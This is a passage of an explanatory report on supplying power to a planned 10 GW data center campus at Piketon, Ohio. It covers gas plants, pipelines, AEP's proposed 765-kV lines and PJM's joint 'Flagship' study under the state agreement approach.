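| 40% | 1.9 billion cubic feet | 33% | 35 million tons |
| 0% | 2.3 billion cubic feet | 38% | 41 million tons |

Actual emissions would probably be toward the lower end of this range, because the operator would use the simple-cycle units mainly as backup. Even the lowest figure equals the emissions of about 5.6 million cars and trucks, based on the conversion Oil & Gas Watch used in its estimate for the first plant. Methane, a stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, also leaks from wells and pipelines, and the figure does not include those leaks. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Backed Gas Plant Could Become Biggest US Power Polluter* (2026) reported that the project would likely be among the largest sources of carbon dioxide in the US power industry.

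### Getting the gas to Pike County

Ohio has plenty of gas, mostly from the Utica shale in the east of the state, and Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI Signs 10 GW Ohio Data Center Lease, Utica Gas Wins Big* (2026) predicts that wells there will supply the campus. Moving the gas is harder, because Appalachian producers can have more than the available pipelines can carry. When the Mountaineer XPress pipeline leaked in October, the Appalachian gas price fell to $1.06, according to Marcellus Drilling News.

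The Department of Energy says a new interstate pipeline will support the plants, without giving its route, size or owner. The 33-mile line that Salley found in state records could be a branch from one of the large interstate pipelines that already cross southern Ohio. But the main pipeline would need at least 1.4 billion cubic feet a day of spare capacity to supply the branch, and other customers may already hold much of the pipeline's capacity under long-term contracts.

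One large pipeline could carry enough gas. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia to Virginia, can move about 2 billion cubic feet a day. Its owners took about six years to build its 303 miles, partly because opponents repeatedly challenged its permits in court. A short branch should be much faster to build, but a new main line or a major expansion would need FERC's approval and could face similar opposition.

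Kinder Morgan is the most obvious candidate to build the gas pipeline to the plants, because it is the only pipeline company in SoftBank's consortium. The trade deal's list of possible projects includes up to $7 billion of gas pipelines and related work for Kinder Morgan, though not specifically in Ohio. In the spring, Inside Climate News found no regulatory filings for a pipeline to the plants.

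The plants would also need firm pipeline service, which is a contractual right to pipeline capacity even on the coldest days, when homes use the most gas for heating. Interruptible service is cheaper, but it would let the pipeline company cut the plants off when the grid was under the most strain. Firm contracts could also help finance the new pipeline.

Mike Hogan, an adviser at the nonprofit Regulatory Assistance Project who used to develop gas plants, expects demand from this project and others to raise heating and electricity bills substantially. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the project would not raise bills, citing an order that data center companies cover the cost of their infrastructure. But a buyer that needs almost a quarter as much gas as Ohio produces can push up the price for everyone on the same pipelines, even if it pays for its own infrastructure.

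### Why the plants cannot run the campus alone

The campus's contracted load is 10.4 GW, so 9.2 GW of gas plants would fall 1.2 GW short even at full output. The shortfall would grow in hot weather, during breakdowns and during maintenance, which operators usually schedule for spring or autumn.

The table compares several situations, assuming that hot weather reduces output by 8 percent and that a large unit supplies 0.6 GW. The shortfalls are measured against the full 10.4 GW.

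| Situation | Output of 9.2 GW of plants | Shortfall | Output of 10.2 GW of plants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit running in cool weather | 9.2 GW | 1.2 GW | 10.2 GW | 0.2 GW |
| Hot afternoon | 8.5 GW | 1.9 GW | 9.4 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Hot afternoon, one large unit fails | 7.9 GW | 2.5 GW | 8.8 GW | 1.6 GW |
| Spring day, 10% of capacity in maintenance, one large unit fails | 7.7 GW | 2.7 GW | 8.6 GW | 1.8 GW |

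The hot-weather shortfalls would be smaller if the developer's ratings already allow for summer heat. The spring shortfall may also be slightly overestimated, because the data centers need less cooling then.

A campus cut off from the grid would need far more generation. Suppose it relied on identical 0.6 GW units, each available 90 percent of the time and failing independently of the others. It would take 18 units, or 10.8 GW, to cover the full load. But all 18 would be available together only

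0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15 percent of the time.

The campus would need 26 units, or 15.6 GW, to have at least 18 available 99.9 percent of the time. That is 50 percent more than its load. A shared pipeline makes the risk greater than calculated, because a single break could stop every plant at once.

Connecting to PJM is much cheaper than building those extra plants, since thousands of generators across the region rarely fail together. The grid can cover a lost unit at Piketon, and the plants can send surplus power to the grid when the data centers use less than expected. With 9.2 GW of plants, if one large unit failed on a hot afternoon while the campus was at full load, the lines into Pike County would have to bring in about 2.5 GW. If the pipeline failed, the lines would have to bring in all 10.4 GW, or the data centers would have to shut down some of their computers.

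## The new 765-kilovolt transmission lines

AEP Ohio plans to serve the campus with three new 765-kilovolt (kV) lines that would meet at Baku, a new substation in Pike County. The lines would bring in the power that the gas plants cannot supply and carry away any surplus. In early December 2026, AEP Ohio still described them as proposals that need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board.

### Three lines and a substation

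AEP would build Baku off Wakefield Mound Road. One line would run east from there to the Gavin substation at Cheshire, in Gallia County. Another would run south to the Hanging Rock substation in Lawrence County, and a third would run north to the Adkins substation near Mt. Sterling.

| Line | Counties | Length | Public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baku-Gavin | Pike, Jackson, Gallia | About 51 miles | Application filed, hearing scheduled for October |
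| Hanging Rock-Baku | Pike, Scioto, Lawrence | About 33 miles of new line, plus 10 miles rebuilt or moved | Open houses scheduled for September |
| Baku-Adkins | Pike, Ross, Pickaway | Probably 50 miles or more | Listed on AEP's project page |

The Gavin line is the furthest along. AEP Ohio described it as about 50 miles long in a June fact sheet, and *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line* (Salley, 2026) gives the proposed route as roughly 51 miles. AEP would build some stretches next to an existing transmission line, so fewer properties would get a power line for the first time.

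The Ohio Farm Bureau, which represents farmers, says that for the Hanging Rock line, AEP would build 33 miles of new line, rebuild 7 miles of existing 765-kV line, and relocate another 3 miles. The Farm Bureau counts only two lines in the project, so AEP may have added or announced the Adkins line later.

AEP's page for the Adkins line lists the counties but doesn't give the length. Mt. Sterling is a little under 50 miles from Piketon in a straight line, and the route will be longer. The Adkins substation may need major additions, because AEP Ohio's *Beatty-Stuart 345-kV Remediation Project* mentions it only in connection with 345-kV lines.

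In its March announcement, AEP Ohio (2026) put the full transmission plan at $4.2 billion without listing the substations it covers. The Farm Bureau gives the Gavin line's cost as about $1.1 billion, or $22 million a mile. At that rate, all three lines would cost around $3.1 billion, leaving about $1 billion for work at Hanging Rock, Adkins and other substations. If the March figure covered only the Gavin and Hanging Rock lines, the Adkins line would add more than $1 billion to it.

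### Why the lines use such a high voltage

The power a line carries depends on its voltage multiplied by its current, so a higher voltage lets it carry the same power with less current. Current heats the wires, and the heat lost rises with the square of the current, so halving the current cuts the loss to a quarter.

Transmission lines have three sets of wires, called phases, and the formula for their combined power is √3 × voltage × current. To deliver 3 GW, a 765-kV line needs about 2,260 amperes in each phase. If each phase has a resistance of 1 ohm over 50 miles, a realistic value for such a line, the loss is

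3 × 2,260² × 1 ohm ≈ 15 MW, or 0.5 percent of the power.

At 345 kV, the same wires would need about 5,020 amperes and would lose 76 MW, five times as much.

AEP says a 765-kV line can move six times as much energy as a 345-kV line. At equal current, it would move only 2.2 times as much. But the difficulty of holding the voltage steady, rather than heat in the wires, usually limits how much a long line can carry. That limit rises with the square of the voltage, which gives a factor of 4.9. Lines at 765 kV also bundle several wires for each phase, which makes it easier for power to flow and brings the total close to six.

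### How much one line can carry

Engineers often estimate a line's capacity with the St. Clair curve, which H. P. St. Clair, an engineer at AEP's predecessor company, published in 1953. The curve gives capacity as a multiple of surge impedance loading, the load at which a line produces as much reactive power as it consumes. Reactive power does no useful work, but a line needs it to maintain its voltage. A line carrying more than its surge impedance loading has to draw reactive power from equipment at its ends.

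Surge impedance loading is the square of the voltage divided by the line's surge impedance, which is about 260 ohms for a typical 765-kV line:

(765 kV)² ÷ 260 ohms ≈ 2.25 GW.

On the St. Clair curve, a 300-mile line can carry about its surge impedance loading, and a 50-mile line can carry about three times that. At 765 kV, a 50-mile line could carry around 6.8 GW.

The equipment at each end may set a lower limit. Circuit breakers for this voltage commonly have a rating of 4,000 amperes, which corresponds to

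√3 × 765 kV × 4,000 amperes ≈ 5.3 GW.

AEP's public descriptions of the Piketon lines don't include a rating. A reasonable range is 5.3 to 6.8 GW per line, and the lower figure is safer for planning.

Transformers are a tighter constraint. PJM's *Reliability analysis update* (2025) gives a normal rating of 1,200 megavolt-amperes, or about 1,200 MW for a load like this one, for each of two transformers in Illinois that convert 765 kV to 345 kV. Baku would need nine such transformers to convert all 10 GW of the campus's power to 345 kV. If one failed, the other eight could carry the load at their longer-term emergency rating of 1,379 megavolt-amperes each. These ratings also support the suspicion that the redevelopment group's figure of 10,000 MW for one transformer at Don Marquis is a mistake.

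### What happens when a line fails

Grid planners assume that equipment will fail. In their basic test, called N-1, they remove one line, transformer or generator from a computer model and check whether anything else becomes overloaded. In an N-2 test, they remove two. In the Illinois case, PJM modeled the winter of 2030 and found that both transformers would be overloaded after N-1 and N-2 outages, so it proposed installing a third.

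The table shows the results of the same reasoning for Baku, assuming that the campus draws 10 GW there, the gas plants connect on site, and the available lines share the flow equally.

| Gas plants running | Power from the grid | Each line, all three working | Each line after one fails | Last line after two fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9.2 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.3 GW | 0.4 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Half, 4.6 GW | 5.4 GW | 1.8 GW | 2.7 GW | 5.4 GW |
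| Only the first plant, 1.77 GW | 8.2 GW | 2.7 GW | 4.1 GW | 8.2 GW |
| None | 10.0 GW | 3.3 GW | 5.0 GW | 10.0 GW |

With three lines, the campus could barely keep its full supply if one line failed while every gas plant was off. If the two remaining lines shared the flow equally, each would carry 5.0 GW, close to the lower estimate of its capacity. In practice the split would be unequal, because more power flows along paths with less impedance, and it would also depend on which power plants were running, so one line could reach its limit while the other still had room.

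Two lines would not be enough for the whole campus without gas plants, because if one failed, the other would have to carry all 10 GW. To keep the remaining line within 5.3 GW, the operator would need at least 4.7 GW of gas plants running on site before the failure. At the higher estimate of line capacity, 3.2 GW would be enough.

The same problem could arise with three lines. AEP has to take each line out of service occasionally for maintenance, and another could fail during that time. AEP would probably schedule the work for when the gas plants were running, or the data centers could agree to reduce their load.

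When all the gas plants are running, a single line could easily supply the remaining 0.8 GW. But AEP must also design the connection for a pipeline failure, which could raise the power flow on the lines from 0.8 GW to 10 GW within minutes.

The load at Baku will probably be slightly below 10 GW. Salley reports that PJM's October filing with federal regulators covers roughly 9,570 MW of data center demand. Adding the first 800 MW, which AEP plans to deliver through Don Marquis, gives 10,370 MW, almost exactly the 10.4 GW contract that Howland reported, so the filing seems to leave out that first stage.

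### Where the gas plants would connect

According to Salley, the same filing places the gas-fired generation at the "Gavin" end of the line. This seems to conflict with the map at the July open house, which showed the first plant just south of the former enrichment plant in Pike County. The later plants may be planned for elsewhere, or "Gavin" may refer to an electrical connection point in PJM's model rather than a building site.

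Plants next to Baku would reduce the power that the lines have to bring in, but plants at Gavin would not, because their output would have to travel about 50 miles to reach the campus. Even with all the plants running, Baku would need close to 10 GW from the lines (bottom row of the table).

The flow would also be less even, because much of the power from plants at Gavin would take the direct line to Baku and the rest would go around through other parts of the network. If the direct line failed, all of it would have to take those longer routes to Hanging Rock and Adkins. PJM will study the lines, the load and the gas plants together, as Howland reported, so its model should show whether the wider network could carry that much power.

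### What a line to Gavin would bring

The Gavin substation is named after a coal plant at Cheshire with a capacity of about 2.6 GW. The plant already sells its output into PJM's market, so a line ending at the substation would not be a dedicated supply for the data centers. Even the plant's entire output would cover only a quarter of the campus's load.

Electricity from different plants mixes in the network, so no one can send one plant's output to one customer along a chosen wire. When the campus draws another 100 MW, generators elsewhere have to produce that much more, plus losses. PJM normally calls on the cheapest available generators, as long as the lines between them and the customer have spare capacity. Those could be coal plants in Ohio, gas plants in Pennsylvania, or nuclear plants in Illinois.

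The line to Gavin would give Baku a strong connection to that network, because Gavin is one of the places where AEP Ohio's highest-voltage lines already pass through southern Ohio. AEP Ohio compares these lines to interstate highways, local transmission lines to four-lane roads, and the lines that reach homes to two-lane roads.

*Application and Exhibits*, from Kentucky Power, another AEP utility, describes a substation with 765-kV lines to Hanging Rock, to Broadford in Virginia and to Culloden in West Virginia. A line from the campus to Hanging Rock would therefore connect it to power plants south and east of Ohio by a route that does not depend on Gavin.

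The Adkins line would lead toward the Columbus area, where other large customers are also waiting for power. It would give Baku a third path if another line failed, but there may be little spare power at the Columbus end on days of high demand there. Power could also flow north from Baku to Columbus when the gas plants produced more than the campus needed.

### The siting case for the Gavin line

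AEP announced the Piketon project in April 2026, and the Gavin line went before the Siting Board as case 26-0426-EL-BTX. That spring, Dale Arnold, who handles energy policy at the Ohio Farm Bureau, told members that the case was in its "pre-application" stage. AEP has since applied for the certificate it needs to begin construction.

To choose a route, AEP first mapped homes, wetlands, historic sites and existing infrastructure between the two substations. It then drew a network of possible segments, asked residents about them at public meetings, and combined the most suitable ones into complete alternative routes. AEP says its proposed route minimizes the effect on residents and the environment while considering cost, length and engineering.

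The board scheduled a public hearing for October 27 at the middle school in Jackson, about halfway along the route. Anyone could testify for or against the line. Three environmental groups that oppose it (the Ohio Environmental Council, the Buckeye Environmental Network and Save Ohio Parks) organized an online information session the week before and another at a Jackson brewery just before the hearing.

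Landowners have practical reasons to object. AEP needs a strip about 200 feet wide, which over 51 miles comes to

51 × 5,280 feet × 200 feet ≈ 54 million square feet, or about 1,240 acres.

Owners would normally keep their land and sell AEP an easement, which gives it permanent rights to use a strip of the land. Farmers could usually still grow crops or graze animals between the towers, but they could not build a house or grow tall trees in the strip. AEP may also cut dangerous trees outside the strip if the easement allows it. If an owner refuses to sell an easement, Ohio law generally lets a utility ask a court to grant one in return for compensation.

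The towers would be visible well beyond the properties they stand on. AEP's June fact sheet listed their height as 155 feet, but its project page now lists 155 to 200 feet. AEP says the final design may change.

AEP responds to these concerns by saying that owners should receive fair compensation and that its routes should disturb communities as little as possible. It also promises to restore land after construction and says its crews try to keep low shrubs in the strip where they can. These commitments help owners whose land the line crosses more than neighbors who only see the towers, because AEP pays for land rights but doesn't compensate people for a changed view.

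The company also says the line will not raise other customers' bills, because the data center developer will pay for it. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Who Pays for AEP's Piketon Power Line?* (2026) questions whether other customers could later have to pay some of the cost.

Local opposition to the data centers themselves has become more visible since the summer. *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026) describes a commissioners' meeting in Waverly on November 24 at which Pike County residents spoke for more than three hours about their land, health and homes in response to the county's proposed terms for SB Energy. The Siting Board does not control those terms, but anger about the campus could bring more people into the remaining siting cases.

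AEP expects a decision on the Gavin line in early 2027. The Hanging Rock line is at least several months behind. It had no case number when AEP scheduled its open houses for September 23 and 24. The Adkins line is probably even further behind.

### How the dates fit the campus schedule

According to AEP's fact sheet, construction of the Gavin line would start in early 2027, as soon as the board is due to decide, and finish in late 2028, with the line entering service at about the same time. This is consistent with AEP's March estimate that power would begin flowing in 2029. A line completed in the last weeks of 2028 would carry little power that year, and AEP may not want to put much load on Baku until another line can back it up.

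The schedule leaves little room for delay between approval and construction. AEP says its surveyors look for several species, including the endangered Indiana bat, which roosts in trees in summer. Wildlife agencies usually ask developers in Ohio to cut trees suitable for roosting only between October and March. If the board approved the lines in April 2027, AEP might have to wait until October to clear much of the forested part of the route. It could start on open farmland before then, but would have little more than a year from October to finish the wooded sections.

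Approval for a transmission line can take much longer than construction. AEP's Wyoming-Jacksons Ferry line, a 765-kV line that runs about 90 miles through West Virginia and Virginia, entered service in 2006, about 16 years after AEP proposed it. AEP spent most of that time seeking permission. That line crossed a national forest and needed approval from two states and from federal agencies, so Baku-Gavin should be much easier. But AEP can build Baku-Gavin in the two years or so it allows only if the board decides on time and few landowners go to court.

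The first 800 MW does not depend on this schedule. The nine buildings that Nvidia expects to open by 2030 would need up to 4.7 GW more, supplied through Baku or by on-site gas plants.

The Gavin line alone could physically carry 4.7 GW, but a single failure would cut off most of the campus. With the Hanging Rock line added, either line could take over if the other failed, even with no gas plants running. AEP therefore needs both lines to supply the first nine buildings reliably from the grid. AEP plans to finish the Gavin line about two and a half years after the first public meetings on it. On the same schedule, the Hanging Rock line would enter service around spring 2029, or in 2030 if it were delayed by a year.

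The other eight buildings would bring the load at Baku to about 9.6 GW. If they opened before the Adkins line, the campus would need more than 4 GW of gas plants running on site to withstand the loss of one of the two existing lines. This assumes the remaining line could carry 5.3 GW, the lower estimate.

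## How PJM is studying the project at Ohio's request

PJM normally studies power plants and large customers separately. At Ohio's request, it plans to study the Piketon data centers, their gas plants and AEP Ohio's 765-kV lines as a single project it calls "Flagship". Ohio made the request through a rarely used procedure that New Jersey first used for offshore wind. In early December 2026, PJM was still waiting for FERC, the federal energy regulator, to rule on the agreement that governs the study.

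### How power plants and large customers normally connect

A company that wants to connect a power plant applies to PJM and joins a queue. PJM studies applications in large groups, called cycles, because plants in the same area depend on the same lines. It uses computer models to find where the new plants would overload the network, and developers pay for the upgrades their plants require. After each round of study, developers have to commit more money or withdraw. If a large plant withdraws, PJM may have to recalculate what the others owe.

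In April 2026 PJM put the study time at one to two years. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) says that 220 GW of proposed plants had just entered the latest cycle, more than all the generating capacity PJM has today. Another 55 GW had already cleared the queue. Thomas, who heads a trade group of power producers, argues that many of these projects are waiting for customers and transmission lines.

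A large customer applies to its local utility instead of joining this queue, and the utility works out what lines and substations the customer needs. The utility presents the need, and later its solution, to PJM's Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee, where states, consumer advocates and other companies can comment. AEP is using this route for the first 800 MW at Piketon. PJM checks that the new equipment would not harm the rest of the grid, but it does not decide whether the equipment is worth building.

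PJM compiles the results in its regional transmission plan. The plan includes upgrades that PJM finds necessary for reliability, "network" projects that new power plants need and pay for, and "supplemental" projects that utilities propose for their own reasons, such as serving a new customer. According to PJM (2026), the 2025 plan includes $148.4 million of network projects in Ohio. AEP's $4.2 billion transmission plan for the campus is 28 times that amount.

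### Why the campus fits this system badly

Studying the gas plants and data centers separately would give a misleading picture of power flows at Piketon. A study of the plants alone would model 10.2 GW flowing out to the rest of PJM, while a study of the data centers alone would model about 10 GW flowing in. If the plants stood next to the data centers and both ran at full capacity, only about 0.2 GW would flow out.

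PJM cannot plan for only 0.2 GW. Besides a pipeline failure, it has to consider a grid disturbance that disconnects the data centers. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost at once after a fault on a transmission line. If the whole Piketon campus did the same while the gas plants were running, three lines would have to carry away

10.2 GW ÷ 3 = 3.4 GW each.

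If one line were out, the other two would carry 5.1 GW each, just under the lower estimate of their capacity. If two were out, the operator would have to shut down about half of the turbines within moments. Neither a plant study nor a load study would normally examine this combination.

The schedules don't match either. If the plants entered a later cycle, their developer would learn what upgrades they needed one to two years after the cycle began, and those upgrades could still change if other developers withdrew. Meanwhile, AEP would have to design lines without knowing how much generation they would connect to. In April, an Energy Central post by someone who had worked closely with PJM for nine years called the plan to add so much generation and load without completed studies "extremely unusual, and frankly, unrealistic".

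The problem extends beyond Ohio. In a June 18 order to PJM, FERC (2026) cited concerns that large customers were not connecting to the transmission system efficiently.

### The state agreement approach

The state agreement approach lets a state ask PJM to plan transmission for its own policy goal if the state accepts responsibility for the cost. Other states don't have to share the goal or help pay for the transmission. The approach dates from around 2012, when the Organization of PJM States wrote to PJM's board about it (OPSI, 2026).

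McGill (2025), in *Maryland Request*, describes how it was working in Maryland, which wanted to connect 8,500 MW of offshore wind by 2031. Combined with New Jersey's experience, this gives the usual sequence:

1. The state makes a formal request. Maryland's came from its utility regulator, acting under a state law that set the wind target.
2. PJM may run an informational study first. Maryland used one to help choose five places where wind power would enter the grid.
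3. PJM and the state sign a study agreement, which FERC must approve.
4. PJM carries out the full analysis and invites companies to propose and price the lines.
5. The state chooses among the proposals, and PJM's board adds the chosen projects to the regional plan.
6. FERC approves the rules for charging the cost to the state's customers.

The Brattle Group, a consulting firm, recommends the approach to states that need transmission lines soon. Brattle's *Pathways to Coordination* (2024) warns that FERC's broader planning reforms could take nearly a decade to lead to construction. A single state can act sooner because it doesn't need its neighbors to agree on what to build.

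### What happened in New Jersey

New Jersey made its request in November 2020 and chose projects in October 2022. The main project was a shared connection point at Larrabee, near the coast, where several wind farms would bring their power ashore. Other projects would strengthen existing lines so they could carry that power inland.

The wind farms were not built on schedule. In August 2025 the state asked the local utility to delay spending on the lines by two and a half years, according to *New Jersey SAA Update* (McGill, 2025). The state later concluded that no large generation projects were under active development there and that continuing was no longer in its customers' interest.

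When the two sides ended the agreement, they canceled 42 projects, 29 of them at Larrabee, and kept six (PJM, 2026). Ten others had already been canceled. The latest cancellations removed about $1.04 billion from PJM's regional plan. FERC accepted the termination on June 22, 2026, and New Jersey customers are still responsible for reasonable costs already incurred.

The Ohio lines would be useful in more situations than New Jersey's, which had little use without the wind farms. If the gas plants were late, the campus would need the lines more because it would have to import its power. If the plants opened but OpenAI left, the lines could carry the plants' output to other customers. The lines would lose most of their purpose only if the data centers and the plants both failed, which is possible because the plants depend on the same group of companies as the data centers and largely on the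 same tenant.

### From Ohio's letter to "Flagship"

Ohio made its request a week before FERC accepted the end of the New Jersey agreement. Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026) reports that Sarah Parrot, the federal energy advocate at the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), wrote to PJM's chief executive, David Mills, on June 15. She asked PJM to use the state agreement approach for the $4.2 billion of lines to the campus.

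The request drew little attention until September 8, when PJM briefed its transmission advisory committee. PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee Agenda* (2026) listed the request as the first planning item, to be presented by McGill, who had presented Maryland's request a year earlier.

On October 13, PJM filed a signed study agreement with FERC. The next day, Howland reported the name "Flagship" and wrote that AEP Ohio would build the 765-kV lines. Because the study apparently leaves out the first 800 MW, a delay in the study would not necessarily delay the first buildings.

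| | New Jersey | Maryland | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Offshore wind | 8,500 MW of offshore wind | Data centers and gas plants at one campus |
| Request | November 2020 | By September 2025 | June 15, 2026 |
| Who proposes the lines | Competing companies | Competing companies | AEP Ohio |
| Position at the latest report | Most projects canceled | Drafting a study agreement in September 2025 | Study agreement filed with FERC |

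Ohio seems to have skipped the competition among companies to build the lines. AEP announced its transmission plan in March, three months before Parrot's letter, and has already applied for permission to build the line to Gavin, so PJM will mostly be testing an existing plan. That should be quicker than starting from scratch, but PJM might not look as hard for a cheaper design, and no other company would be bidding to build the lines for less.

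Speed matters because AEP wants to start construction in early 2027. In New Jersey, almost two years passed between the state's request and the choice of projects. At that pace, Ohio would have its answer in the spring of 2028, only months before AEP plans to finish the Gavin line.

### What the study would settle

PJM's study should show which parts of the existing network would need strengthening. PJM normally checks for overloads, and checks that voltages stay within limits and generators keep running in step with the grid after a fault. It also checks whether existing circuit breakers could interrupt a short circuit. Every new generator feeds extra current into a nearby fault, so adding 77 turbines could require replacing breakers at substations some distance from the campus.

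The result of PJM's study could change the project's cost. In New Jersey, 13 of the 42 projects canceled in 2026 were meant to fix problems that wind power would have caused on existing lines. Ohio's $4.2 billion plan may already include some similar fixes, but PJM could find that more are needed.

Even with a favorable result, AEP and the plants' developer would need their state permits before they could build. The result also would not show whether PJM has enough power for the campus if the plants are late.

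According to Marcellus Drilling News, the agreement lets the gas plants skip PJM's ordinary queue. The main advantage is that they would not have to wait for results alongside hundreds of other projects. PJM will still study them as part of Flagship, and they would still need agreements that set the terms of their connection.

This goes further than New Jersey's arrangement, in which the state planned lines for the wind farms but their developers still had to apply through the queue. It is probably the part of the agreement that is most valuable to SoftBank and that competitors have the most reason to challenge.

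### What federal regulators have to decide

FERC has to decide whether the study agreement is reasonable and whether it unfairly favors the project over others. Federal law prohibits "undue" discrimination but allows different treatment for customers in different circumstances. PJM can argue that no other project combines 10 GW of load, matching generation and a state's formal request. An opponent could reply that the developer of any large project can describe it as unique.

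In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have cut power first to large customers that lacked matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. The state authority objection is weaker at Piketon because Ohio asked for the study, but the concern about discrimination could still apply to the exemption from the queue.

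PJM has since proposed a study process similar to Flagship's for everyone. Howland (2026) reported on November 17, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, that PJM wants to study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. If FERC approves the proposal, later campuses may not need a state to make a special request. It would also be harder to argue that a joint study is itself unfair, although other developers could still object that Flagship got one first.

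A filing like PJM's normally takes effect after 60 days unless FERC rejects it, suspends it or asks for more information. That period ends on December 12, 2026. FERC had not publicly announced a decision by early December. Even if it accepts the agreement, it may later have to rule on how the lines' cost is recovered and on the plants' connection agreements.

### The arguments over Ohio's route

The strongest argument for Flagship is that PJM needs to know how the plants, lines and data centers would affect one another before companies spend tens of billions of dollars on them, but under its ordinary procedures it would find out late or only in part. A joint study could also save money by avoiding upgrades that would be needed only if the plants or the data centers were built without the other.

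In May testimony to Ohio legislators, PJM (2026) described another fast route for power plants, open to those that have agreements with large customers and support from their state. Each plant must provide at least 250 MW of dependable capacity, and PJM will take only ten projects a year. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power* that PJM had approved two battery projects and a gas plant expansion, which it expects to be running by mid-2029.

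The Piketon plants might qualify for the expedited track, but if SoftBank split them into plants the size of the first one, they would take up more than half of the places available in a year. The track also covers only generators, so AEP would still have to plan the lines separately. Flagship avoids both problems.

Competing power producers have a reasonable complaint. Developers have paid large deposits and spent years getting through the queue, and Thomas's 55 GW could serve data centers without any exemption. If PJM reserves room on the network for Flagship, developers behind it may have to pay for upgrades they would not otherwise have needed. But much of the 55 GW is far from southern Ohio, and those projects would not provide the lines the campus needs. PJM could answer most of the complaint by charging Flagship for every upgrade it causes, including any identified in later studies.

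Officials in other states worry about reliability and cost. The PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) wrote to Mills in June that PJM needed a way to ensure that its 67 million customers would not lose power before large data centers did. The Piketon project has promised to cut its use or supply backup power in emergencies, which partly addresses this concern. But that promise covers only one project, and FERC has since rejected most of the plan that would have set a general rule.

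In July, consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's June order did not protect households from the cost of transmission lines for data centers, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* (2026), from Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, blames existing PJM rules. Ohio's approach protects customers in other states fairly well, because the requesting state accepts the cost under the state agreement approach. Customers in Ohio have less protection and must rely on SB Energy's promise to pay.

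Ohio's consumer advocate has been asking for more scrutiny of utility projects. The Ohio Office of the Consumers' Counsel (2026) asked whether a 1,000 MW customer that AEP wants to connect in Kentucky had signed a binding service agreement. *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint* (Howland, 2026) reports that the office has also complained that Ohio utilities planned more than $4.3 billion of local transmission over three years without adequate oversight. The lines for this campus would cost almost as much.

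On the first point, AEP replies that it already counts the 10.4 GW at Piketon as contracted. The state agreement approach provides better oversight than treating the lines as ordinary supplemental projects, because it brings in FERC and a fuller PJM study. Oversight would improve further if PJM compared AEP's plan with real alternatives.

Ohio's request also differs from Maryland's in purpose. Maryland based its request on a law with a specific wind target, while Ohio wants to use the same procedure for one private development. PUCO can argue that attracting industry and new power plants is a legitimate state goal. PUCO (2026) took a related position in September, when it asked FERC to apply PJM's proposed rules on new power supplies to data centers and cryptocurrency miners but to exempt traditional manufacturers. But if one campus counts as a public policy goal, other states can make the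 same request for projects they favor, and PJM could end up with a second queue run by state governments.

### Plants with no grid connection

Some Ohio data centers avoid PJM almost entirely. The gas plants that the Siting Board approved on November 19 at Ashville and Millersport will each supply only the data center next door, an arrangement engineers call "behind the meter". Unlike some behind-the-meter plants, these will have no connection to the grid.

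Ohio has encouraged this design since spring 2025, when legislators passed a law allowing companies to build private power plants. Such plants bypass much of PJM's approval process, according to *Could Ohio change how it gets electricity* (2025). A presentation by the chair of PUCO lists siting reviews of 45 to 90 days for several types of expedited cases, compared with 150 days for a standard application. The presentation also lists Piketon alongside Ashville and Millersport, although Piketon's plants would connect to the grid.

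| | Connected to the grid, as planned at Piketon | Isolated, as at Ashville and Millersport |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's approval | PJM must study the plants and lines | The developer avoids most of the process |
| New transmission lines | AEP plans $4.2 billion of them | None |
| A turbine fails | Other plants in PJM can make up the difference | The site needs spare turbines or batteries, or must shut down computers |
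| The grid runs short of power | The campus may have to cut its use | The data center can keep running |
| The data center closes | The plants can sell to other customers | The plants have no customer |

The Millersport project, Fairfield Energy Center, is an example of the backup power a site needs when it is isolated from the grid. Its developer will build a 1,040 MW battery beside 1,350 MW of gas generation, so the battery could briefly replace about three-quarters of the plant's output. Such batteries usually run for a few hours, which is long enough to start a spare turbine but not to repair a broken pipeline.

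Isolation is harder to justify at Piketon's scale. The campus would be more than seven times the size of the Fairfield plant. Without a grid connection, it would need about 5 GW of spare turbines and would lose the first 800 MW from AEP, which is probably its cheapest power.

The campus could still use isolated plants for a time. Ohio's governor told PJM in February that behind-the-meter plants let data centers start operating without affecting the regional grid (DeWine, 2026). If FERC or PJM delayed Flagship, SoftBank could use some of its first turbines to power data centers wired separately from AEP's network. SoftBank has not announced such a plan, and those data centers would have no backup from PJM until the lines were ready.

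## Whether the regional grid has enough power

PJM does not have enough power plants to meet its reliability target for 2028, when the campus is due to open. Its July 2026 auction for the 12 months from June 2028 fell 6,831 MW short, and the demand forecast used in it probably left out most of the campus's demand. If the gas plants open on schedule, the campus would need some power from the rest of PJM when the grid is most strained. If the plants are two years late, the campus would need almost as much extra supply by 2032 as the auction was short.

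### How PJM decides how much supply it needs

PJM forecasts the peak load for each "delivery year", which runs from June to the following May. It adds a reserve margin because some plants will be out of service at the peak and extreme weather can push demand above the forecast. PJM sets the margin so that supply should fall short on only one day in ten years. The target for 2028/29 is 20 percent, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). In August, Rocha-Garrido (2026), presenting for PJM, recommended 20.4 percent for 2029/30.

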